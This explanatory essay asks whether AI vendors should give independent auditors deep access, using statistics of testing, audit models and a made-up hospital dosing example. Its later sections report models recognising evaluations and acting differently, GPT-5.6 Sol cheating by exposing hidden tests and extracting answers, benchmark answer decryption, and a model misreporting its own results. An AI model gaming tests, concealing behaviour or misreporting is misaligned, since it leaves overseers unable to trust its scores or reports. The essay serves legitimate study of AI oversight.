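# Should AI vendors hire independent engineers and auditors to understand their systems as well as test them?

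## What the question is and who would do the work

An AI vendor is a company that builds an AI system and supplies it to others. Vendors range from frontier laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose models, to firms that make a single piece of medical software. When vendors argue that a system is safe, they mostly rely on testing, in which someone gives the system inputs and judges its outputs without needing to know how it produces them. Understanding a system, by contrast, means being able to explain, from its design, training, internal workings and surrounding controls, why it behaves as it does and when that behavior would change.

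The question is whether vendors should hire independent people to understand their systems in that way, as well as to test them. It matters most in safety-critical deployment, meaning the release or internal use of a system whose failure could cause death, serious injury or large-scale damage. OpenAI's chief executive promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" in September 2026, though the programme that followed was narrower, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Six companies have also voluntarily pledged to the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

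### An invented example

Suppose a vendor sells hospitals an assistant that drafts medication instructions. (The vendor, the product and its faults are made up.) When a doctor orders a drug, the assistant reads the order and the patient's record, then writes the instructions that a nurse or patient will follow. Pharmacists wrote 10,000 test cases with known correct answers, and the assistant passed every one.

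A tester can report that this version of the assistant, at these settings, got these 10,000 cases right. If the cases are a fair sample of what hospitals will send, errors on similar cases are probably rare, and a statistician can estimate how rare. A good tester also tries inputs likely to cause errors, such as misspelt drug names or two patients' records pasted together. A large part of testing's appeal is that it doesn't require a theory of how the assistant works.

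But the tester cannot say why the doses were right. If a drug's dose is 15 mg per kilogram of body weight, the assistant may do the multiplication, or it may have learned the usual adult dose, 1,000 mg, and write that whatever the patient weighs. For a 70 kg adult, the two methods give 1,050 mg and 1,000 mg, and a pharmacist would probably accept either. For a 12 kg child, they give 180 mg and 1,000 mg. If the 10,000 cases include no small children, both methods get the same score.

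An engineer who understood the assistant would know which method it uses and why. Perhaps the last round of training rewarded drafts that pharmacists accepted without edits, and nearly all of those drafts were for adults. The engineer could also predict when the good results would stop. That would happen when a children's ward starts using the product or, if the assistant does multiply, when a hospital starts recording weight in pounds.

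A tester could catch the same fault by adding toddlers to the test set, but it is hard to know that toddlers are missing. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an AI system accepts so many possible inputs that examiners who see only inputs and outputs must rely on rules of thumb to choose which inputs to try.

### The model and the organisation around it

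Independent engineers and auditors would need to understand both the model (the trained network) and the organisation around it, which call for different skills. Understanding the organisation means knowing who decided what to train on, who watches for errors after the sale, and who can approve a release.

Suppose the vendor also wrote a dose ceiling, a simple filter that blocks any draft above the maximum for the patient's age. With the filter on, the fixed-dose habit harms nobody. Then nurses complain about false alarms, and a product manager turns the filter off. Studying the model, however closely, would not reveal this. Anyone assessing the system also has to know who can turn the filter off and whether anybody else must agree first.

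*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. It describes several ways to make this error, which also apply to the hospital. An auditor may study the flagship product while the vendor ships an unexamined variant tuned for one hospital chain. The model may stay the same while its standing instructions, its filters or the drug database it consults change. Components that are safe alone may be dangerous together, as when someone connects the drafting assistant to a machine that dispenses pills. A vendor may guard its public product well but leave the servers that store the model exposed, so that a thief can take the model and run it without safeguards.

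Their remedy is to examine the whole company: its models and systems, computing hardware, and governance. Governance matters partly because it affects everything else. An auditor who knows who wrote a safety document, and what that person stood to gain, can better judge how far to trust it. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments and so have an interest in broad ones, but the filter shows that the point does not depend on that interest.

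### What an examiner can see

How much an examiner can learn about either object depends on access. Casper and colleagues distinguish black-box, white-box and grey-box access. Black-box access only lets an examiner enter inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the examiner see the model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the values that pass through the network as it handles one input) and its gradients (which show how small changes would shift the output). The examiner can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities the assistant gave to "1,000" and "180" before it wrote one of them.

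A black-box examiner of the hospital assistant has to guess which orders might cause an error, or search for them by trial and error. With gradients, an examiner can compute which change to an order pushes the model most strongly towards a wrong dose. With activations, the examiner can look for the step at which the model combines body weight with the dose per kilogram, if there is such a step. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that don't appear in ordinary use.

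None of that explains why the vendor trained the model as it did. Casper and colleagues therefore add outside-the-box access, which covers source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and the results of the vendor's own tests. Checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at particular moments in its training, also help. Someone who has several can see when the fixed-dose habit appeared.

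Definitions of white-box access vary. Brundage and colleagues include training data, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, includes the training procedure and source code but typically not the data. A statement that an auditor "had white-box access" is therefore unclear without a list of what the auditor could access.

Vendors reasonably worry about giving outsiders access to weights, which are valuable and easy to copy. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise, "de facto" white-box access, in which examiners run whatever procedures they like on the model but cannot take the weights away. A large model can have many billions of weights, though, and even someone who has all of them may be unable to explain how the model arrived at a single dose.

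A small vendor that builds its assistant on a frontier laboratory's model through a paid API may have little more than black-box access to the most important component of its own product. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of such a firm would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model.

### Who might do it

Independent examiners are free from pressure by the people whose work they examine. Their independence depends on who pays them, whom they report to, who chooses the questions, and whether they have the right to publish. An examiner can be independent in some of these ways but not others.

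Four groups might do the work, three of them inside the company. Product engineers build the system and know it best, but they would be examining their own decisions. A safety team works on making the company's systems safe and reports to its management. Brundage and colleagues say such teams face pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early to keep a release on schedule. Internal audit checks the company's risk management and reports to the board, independently of management. Brundage and colleagues think safety teams and internal audit have some independence from product teams, but not enough to give outsiders credible assurance on their own.

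The remaining group comes from outside the company and has one of two roles. An external auditor checks a company's claims or practices against stated criteria. An embedded assessor evaluates the company while working inside it for a time, with access to some internal systems, records and staff.

| Group | Reports to | Who pays | What it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product engineers | Product managers | The vendor | Nearly everything about the part they build |
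| Safety team | The vendor's management | The vendor | Model internals, training records and test results, as far as management permits |
| Internal audit | The vendor's board | The vendor | Records, decisions and staff across the company; model internals if its remit and skills extend to them |
| External auditor | Its own organisation | The vendor, donors or both | Whatever the contract grants, often black-box access plus some documents |
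| Embedded assessor | Its own organisation | Varies; sometimes not the vendor | Selected internal models, records and staff |

The outsiders' rows cover varied arrangements, because most of the terms depend on the contract. Under a recent agreement with OpenAI, for example, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce is independent in pay, largely independent in what it may conclude, and much less independent in what it may examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's premises. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves the visiting staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that exist only inside the company. The unredacted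 findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, six people for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under.

Evaluators who stay outside face similar terms. When METR (2026), another nonprofit evaluator, examined OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. The vendor can also help choose the questions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles that it wants outside assessors to work to.

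### Where people disagree

One view is that good testing is enough, because patients receive the assistant's outputs and never its activations. Black-box tests measure how the system really behaves, work for any internal design, and cost little to repeat. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes these strengths, but it treats black-box access as the least an auditor should have and does not call it sufficient. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, and claimed that there would always be better ways to verify performance "than direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated. Even if Google was right about source code, what a model has learned lies mostly in its weights, so the claim does not weaken the case for examining those. Somebody who thinks testing is enough would respond to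 the story of the 12 kg child by writing better test cases. The dispute is then about whether people can think of the right cases without first having an explanation.

The industry's position is that a developer's own staff should understand its systems, while outsiders test them and confirm its findings. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are frontier developers, argues that outside assessment can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems deeply. Outsiders repeat or review the developer's evaluations, try their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. They may also check whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion that a model is safe. The Forum would give them "only the minimum information necessary" and protect weights and training data. OpenAI likewise describes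 outside assessors as an independent layer alongside its internal work. This arrangement protects secrets and uses the knowledge insiders already have, but outsiders get their explanation of the system from people who have an interest in believing it.

Others want independent people to have deep access themselves. Casper and colleagues warn that a vendor who knows the tests can correct the system's outputs on them without fixing the underlying flaw, and that an examiner limited to the same tests would not notice. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for evaluators to have access equivalent to that of a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for customers' data, and would bar evaluators from accepting any payment that depends on their findings.

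Brundage and colleagues turn the same idea into a scale of four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months with black-box access to one system and take most company statements on trust.
- The next adds months of work, grey-box access and staff interviews, and auditors re-run a sample of the company's own evaluations.
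- Above that come white-box access and an engagement of several years, in which auditors may examine any area of concern.
- The highest involves continuous checks designed to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive.

Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, start at $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level and reach several million dollars a year for the upper two. They considered neither of the upper two levels feasible in January 2026. The estimates are meant for frontier companies, and even the lowest figure might be a serious expense for the maker of a hospital assistant.

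The most demanding position is that vendors should not choose their own examiners. Even an auditor whose fee is fixed in advance may hope for another contract, or for access to the next model, and go easy on the company without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues accept this reasoning and note that letting companies pick their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. They list other possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, and an industry-wide levy, but recommend none of them yet because there is little evidence on how well each works. They also estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred full-time staff on the safety evaluation of frontier AI, so whoever chose the auditors would draw on much the same small pool as vendors do now.

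## Theory: what testing can and cannot establish

Statisticians can calculate fairly precisely how much evidence a run of clean tests provides, if the tests resemble real use and the system stays the same. The calculation can also take into account knowledge of how the system works.

### How much a clean run is worth

Let p be the probability that the hospital assistant gets a randomly chosen order wrong. It gets one order right with probability 1 − p, and n independent orders in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run is evidence against a given failure rate only if that rate would make such a run unlikely. By convention "unlikely" means 5%, so one sets (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

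n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p. Therefore, n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n, at 95% confidence.

The assistant passed all 10,000 test cases, but it could still fail 3 times in 10,000 uses. An assistant with that failure rate would pass the whole test set one time in twenty. The true rate may well be zero, but a hospital group that sends 10,000 orders a week could see three wrong doses a week. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, the vendor would need about 30 million tests without a failure. If one test fails, it would need about 47 million in total.

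### What knowledge of the system adds

Someone who has studied the assistant has evidence besides the test record, and Bayes' rule combines the two. Let q be the probability, before any testing, that a particular fault is absent. Let p now be the chance that the fault, if present, spoils any one test. (Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, call roughly this quantity a program's "testability".) If the fault is absent, every test passes. If it is present, all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean tests, the probability that the fault is absent is therefore

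q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ)

For a fault that would spoil 1 order in 10,000, and 10,000 clean tests, (1 − p)ⁿ is about 0.37. Someone who started at q = 0.5 ends at about 0.73, and someone who started at 0.9 ends at about 0.96. The result depends heavily on how often the fault would show itself:

| Belief before testing (q) | Fault spoils 1 in 1,000 | Fault spoils 1 in 10,000 | Fault spoils 1 in 1,000,000 |
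|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | over 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | over 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

*Probability that the fault is absent after 10,000 clean tests.*

Testing can show whether a system has a frequent fault, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But if a fault occurs only once in a million times, 10,000 tests barely change anyone's belief about whether it exists. If that fault can kill, the vendor is relying almost entirely on its prior belief, q.

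Knowledge can also raise p. An engineer who suspects the fixed-dose habit can test the assistant on orders for small children, where the habit would cause errors in nearly all cases. A dozen such tests may settle a question that 10,000 ordinary orders left open. They are little help in estimating the overall failure rate, because they don't sample ordinary use.

Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, suggest two grounds for starting at 0.9. The same organisation may have used the same process to make a series of similar products that proved free of faults, or the checks on this product may be of a kind known to catch a high share of all faults. Both grounds depend on records, which are never perfect because nobody can be certain that an old product had no faults. An expert's hunch is not a good substitute. People judge probabilities well when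 they get quick feedback, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do, but an expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

A good track record justifies less confidence than one might think. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, state that after n successes in n projects, and with no other information, the chance that the next project succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a vendor whose ten previous products were all flawless, that is 11/12, or about 92%. The formula assumes the new product is the same kind of thing as the earlier ones, which is doubtful when the vendor has retrained a neural network on new data.

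Engineers who overestimate their understanding of a system can lead a vendor to understate the risk and test too little. Suppose an engineer claims q = 0.9 because of a neat explanation that justifies only 0.5. After 10,000 clean tests, the vendor reports a 4% chance that the fault remains, when the correct figure is 27%. The vendor may also stop testing too early. Reaching 95% confidence takes about 7,500 clean tests from q = 0.9 but about 29,400 from q = 0.5. If the vendor stops at 7,500, the correct confidence is only 68%.

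Choosing the other inputs badly can be similarly harmful. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when tests produce few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on what the assessor assumed beforehand. Assessors can address this by stating only the assumptions they can defend and taking the worst case consistent with them. Strigini and Povyakalo do this for p, which is unknown for a fault nobody has found. Even then, q makes a large difference. If a system has run for a year without failure, the chance of a second year without failure is above 80% starting from q = 0.5, and above 95% starting from q = 0.9.

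They also show why neither kind of evidence is enough alone. If engineers are 90% sure that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic fault, that might technically satisfy a rule that such failures are not expected in the fleet's lifetime. But if the remaining 10% includes faults that would cause a catastrophe on 1 flight in 100, few people would board. Ruling out a fault that bad takes only about 300 clean flights, so a modest amount of testing covers the case in which the engineers are wrong.

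### The reliability papers of 1993

Some aircraft systems must have less than a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure over a flight. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to demonstrate this by testing. For a ten-hour flight, the average time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. At that rate, it would take more than a million years on average to see a single failure when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

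Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined ways around this. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after one repair to under 0.001 after six. On that trend the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Another approach is to have separate teams write versions of the program and take a vote among the outputs. This works if the versions fail independently, but Butler and Finelli saw no practical way to prove that they do. They concluded that modelling the program's internal structure would also require an impractical amount of testing.

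They allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but run quickly on a test bench, because these can accumulate enough tests. The hospital assistant is a bit like this, since orders arrive at human pace and the vendor can run thousands of copies overnight. But somebody has to decide whether each draft is right. If a pharmacist takes one minute per draft, 30 million drafts take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Automatic marking is faster, but an answer key that is wrong once in 100,000 cases cannot support a claim of one error in 10 million. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They wrote that cheap computing had made enormous test runs feasible, so the doubt was now about whether the test equipment and the answer key were reliable.

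In "Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems" (1993), Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian reasoning to reach much the same conclusion as Butler and Finelli. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the odds are even that it will run for as long again without failing. Testers who want even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure. Anyone who claims a million hours after testing for only a thousand must have more or less believed that claim before testing began.

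Littlewood and Strigini criticized the alternatives to testing almost as strongly as testing itself. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program, which may not match the world. Good engineering practice helps, but the evidence that it works was thin. Combining a good process with a long, failure-free test gave more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more. The 1993 papers therefore do not show that understanding can fill the whole gap that testing leaves. In 2011 they complained that, after two decades, people still did not collect figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

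One solution is to rely less on the software. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. The hospital's dose ceiling is this kind of protection, but it helps less than it appears to if the assistant and the filter both read the same wrong age from the patient's record.

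### When tests do not resemble use

The 3/n bound holds only if the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to use a figure from one environment to work out the figure for another. Ten thousand tests on adult orders therefore bound the assistant's failure rate only for adult orders, and a children's ward that starts using it has no relevant tests to rely on.

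Records from real use may lack the detail needed to assess a system's safety. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. Their worked example has 50,000 decisions, including two false alarms and two missed dangers. A coarser log would show these only as four failures. They prove that an assessor using the coarser log can be dangerously optimistic, even while trying to be cautious. A hospital log that listed a "dose error" without recording whether the dose was too high or too low would have the same weakness.

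Language models are also hard to test because they can answer the same question differently each time, or answer one wording correctly and fail on a near copy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in families of four close variants, and the researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. A stricter score estimates how often a model would get sixteen answers right in a row, four on each variant. On that score, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

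Part of that drop is arithmetic, since sixteen successes are harder to get than one. On average across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time and half from questions that it got right on only some tries. The percentages do not carry over to a hospital, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual human raters got about 91% of the original questions right. But the unevenness of the models' failures matters for any test set. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few failures. A vendor that had tested only one of those three would have seen almost nothing wrong.

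The 3/n bound holds despite random variation, because it concerns the average over many orders. But with that variation, one correct draft for an order doesn't guarantee another when the same order comes in again.

The bound also holds only if the tested system is the one in use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a bad repair can do unlimited harm, and that the only sure way to trust a repaired program is to run it for a long time again. Vendors of AI systems change their models often. Kelly and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash while writing their exam but could not score the model, because by then requests for it went to its successor. A hospital assistant built on a model that changed this way would have no test record of its own. Salako and Muhammad review statistical methods for carrying evidence across a change, but these methods require an argument that the change did not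 make things worse, which only somebody who knows what changed can make.

### Models that recognise a test

Many language models can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. They could therefore behave differently when tested, unlike a pressure valve, which behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports this ability across 37 openly available models from seven families. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of six models. In every model, activations from at least one layer separated test prompts from real ones better than chance.

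Checking a model's answers for remarks about being tested would miss most cases in which the model recognizes a test. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions.

It is less clear how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes adding a line to a programming task that identified it as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it tentative. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition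 Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its scores, with correct and false aims moving them in opposite directions. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also behave badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences.

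If the assistant behaves more carefully in tests than on the ward, more testing cannot fix the problem, because even 30 million clean tests only show how it behaves in tests. The evaluator has to find out how the model interprets its situation, which is partly a question about its internals. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of testing Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research saw no flagrant misbehavior in early testing, but the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. Anthropic, which had the weights, suppressed one internal pattern linked to recognising tests. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more.

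Some experimental evidence suggests that adjusting a model's activations can stop it from behaving differently in tests. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write code differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in tests as it would in use. Because they had trained the model to behave this way, they knew what behavior to expect in use and could check whether the adjustment worked. Nobody has that knowledge of a commercial model, and adjusting its activations might also disturb other behavior.

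Even inside access does not guarantee a usable estimate of how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. Anthropic's investigators used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, on transcripts of safety audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. They found that test awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company barely estimated the size or direction of the effect on behavior. Without those estimates, a reader cannot correct the audit's results for test awareness.

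### Models that exploit a test

A model can also get a good score without doing the task. In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer.

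The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement. Besides the cheating, the test set had few long tasks. Only five of the 228 were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, but it based this on the general trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. So when the outside test did not produce a reliable measurement, part of the evidence for the safety conclusion came from the vendor.

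Other evaluations have had similar problems. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR's estimate for an earlier model, GPT-5.4, fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers removed successes gained by cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted the answers. OpenAI now asks evaluators to check for cheating, test answers that have leaked into training data or onto the web, faulty questions, refusals, and deliberate underperformance.

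METR was partly reassured by the cheating because it was fairly overt and OpenAI had caught and reported similar incidents. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might worry it more. Such a model might have become better behaved or might have learned to avoid detection, and the test results would be equally clean in either case. In the Bayesian formula, a fault that stays hidden during tests has a p close to zero, so clean tests barely change q. METR says that telling better behavior from concealment requires "deep access to internal systems", which ordinary testing before release does not provide.

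### The case for testing

Testing is still needed. It works even on a neural network that nobody can explain, and many uses don't require a failure rate as low as 1 in 10 million. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons also make mistakes and a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. If pharmacists made a serious error in 1 draft in 1,000, about 3,000 representative tests without a serious error would show that the assistant was no worse.

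Other people can also repeat a test more easily than they can repeat an expert's judgment. But publishing the questions so that others can use them lets them leak into training data. Kelly and colleagues therefore released 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Outsiders can check the method and run the public questions, but they have to trust Google about the private ones.

Above all, tests catch mistakes that expert reasoning would miss. Butler and Finelli describe how Knight and Leveson ran 27 programs written by separate teams on a million inputs. They found far more shared failures than there would have been if the programs had failed independently, as it once seemed sensible to assume. Intuition can also mislead people about AI systems. In Kelly and colleagues' study, the kinds of question that people found easiest, such as counting objects, were often the ones that models found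 hardest, so a sensible guess about where a model would fail would usually have been wrong.

Even specialists can mistake a real failure for a testing error. When peralice first ran Claude Fable 5.2, the model cheated so rarely, and its accounts of its own work were so plausible, that the few attempts marked as cheating looked like bugs in the grading software. Closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code and that the grader had marked those attempts correctly.

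## Theory: who should examine the system, and who should pay them

People who know a system well can answer questions that tests leave open, but most of them work for the vendor. An engineer who has spent two years on the hospital assistant remembers what the last round of training rewarded. An outside auditor may take weeks to find this out, or may never do so if nobody mentions it. But unlike the auditor, the engineer reports to a manager at the vendor, receives a bonus from the company and may own shares in it.

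*The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (2025), a paper in the economics of accounting, models this pressure. A manager reports a figure r to an auditor who believes that the right figure is X. The auditor loses (r − X)² by accepting the report, so a large exaggeration hurts much more than a small one. The auditor loses a fixed amount, π², by rejecting it, and therefore accepts any figure within π of X. In the model, an independent auditor is one with a small π, who loses little by rejecting a report.

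Suppose a vendor wants to publish a safety score out of 100, and the true score is a hypothetical 90. A staff engineer knows this but would suffer for blocking the release, so the engineer's π is 8 and the engineer approves a score of 98. An outside auditor has a π of 1 but doesn't know about the last round of training, thinks the right score is 95, and approves a 96. Both scores are too high, the first because the engineer was afraid and the second because the auditor didn't know enough. The vendor can reduce the first error by making it safer for insiders to object, and the second by showing outsiders more.

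### Internal audit and the three lines

Most listed companies, and banks especially, divide responsibility for risk according to the Three Lines Model, a framework from the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line makes and sells the product and manages its risks. The second line gives the first expert help, and also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which stays out of day-to-day operations and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. At an AI vendor, the product engineers would be in the first line and the safety team in the second.

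Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains why a board needs the third line. Directors are legally responsible for overseeing risk, but non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company mostly from the executives they supervise. The chief risk officer tells them how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells them how far to trust that assessment. If the safety team reported that the hospital assistant had passed all 10,000 test cases, internal audit might add that the assistant's own developers had chosen the cases, none of which involved small children.

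A developer's evaluations can mislead its board in several ways, and Schuett thinks internal auditors could look for each of them. The developer may not have tested for some ability. Results from the laboratory may not carry over to real use. The people who ran the tests may play down bad results because they want the release to go ahead. Most tests also show what a model did but not why. Internal auditors could question how the company chooses its tests, sit in on discussions of the results and, if they have the skill, run experiments to see whether the model can deceive its evaluators.

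They could also check whether the company follows its own safety rules. Some frontier developers have promised to pause if their safeguards are too weak for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong reason to find them adequate. An engineer who disagreed could go to internal audit, which doesn't report to the engineer's manager and can handle company secrets.

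Schuett cites OpenAI's 2023 crisis as an example of what can happen when a board distrusts its information. Directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld important information, and some of them then had to resign. Schuett doesn't claim that internal audit would have changed this. Studies of other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but this may be because well-run companies are more willing to pay for it.

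Internal audit has weaknesses too. It can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks internal auditors could have added weeks or months if they had found flaws in the methods. Senior managers also often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent, so Schuett wants external auditors as well. In 2024 Schuett saw no public sign that any frontier developer had an internal audit function.

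### Four choices in setting it up

A vendor that wants internal audit has to decide what the auditors examine, who they are, how often they work and what they may see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares the options for each decision. The comparison is based on auditing standards and published cases, not trials at AI companies.

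Auditors can examine the model, the system of controls around it, or the governance that decides when to release it. Examining the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it requires scarce specialists, delays releases and goes out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Governance audits are cheap and stay valid longest, but a company can have sound procedures on paper while its technology fails. The credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, yet it left known security holes open and suffered a major breach in 2017. At the hospital vendor, a governance audit would find that a product manager can turn off the dose ceiling alone. A system audit would show whether anyone would notice, but only an examination of the model would reveal the fixed-dose habit.

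Staff auditors work within the company's security arrangements and remember what happened in previous years, but outsiders may doubt their independence. If they come from the technical teams, they may also audit controls they helped design. An outside firm can start quickly and has established methods, but it knows less about the product, and sensitive data has to leave the company. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a permanent head of audit sets the plan and brings in specialists for particular jobs. The most sensitive material can then stay with the head of audit, although it may become unclear who is responsible for what. A company can also change its approach over time. The British bank Monzo began by outsourcing its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with outside specialists, and by 2024 did most of it in-house.

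Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year. Frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so about three would come out between yearly audits. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take safety staff away from safety work to answer questions and find documents. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest yearly audits of governance, extra audits of the model after an incident or an unexpected jump in ability, and quick six-to-eight-week reviews when something new comes up. Software can check access logs and similar records continuously, though someone also has to check the software.

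What auditors may see limits what they can conclude:

| Information | What it lets an auditor judge | Security risk if it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Structural: organisation charts, policies, board papers | Who is supposed to decide what | Low |
| Procedural: internal procedures, system documentation | Whether a control is well designed | Moderate |
| Operational: interviews, incident records | Whether people use the control as designed | Medium to high |
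| Technical: weights, logs, test results, code | Whether the model and its controls behave as described | Highest |

An auditor who sees only the first two kinds can say that the dose ceiling is a good idea and that the vendor's manual requires it, but not whether it is switched on. When a company withholds technical information, Gomez and colleagues want its auditors to offer only limited assurance and to explain how the gap affects their findings.

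### What outside auditors would examine

Outsiders need more access to reach the same depth. With that access, the auditors Brundage and colleagues propose would check a frontier company's own claims and compare its practices with its policies, the law and industry good practice. Their audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also examine models the company uses only internally.

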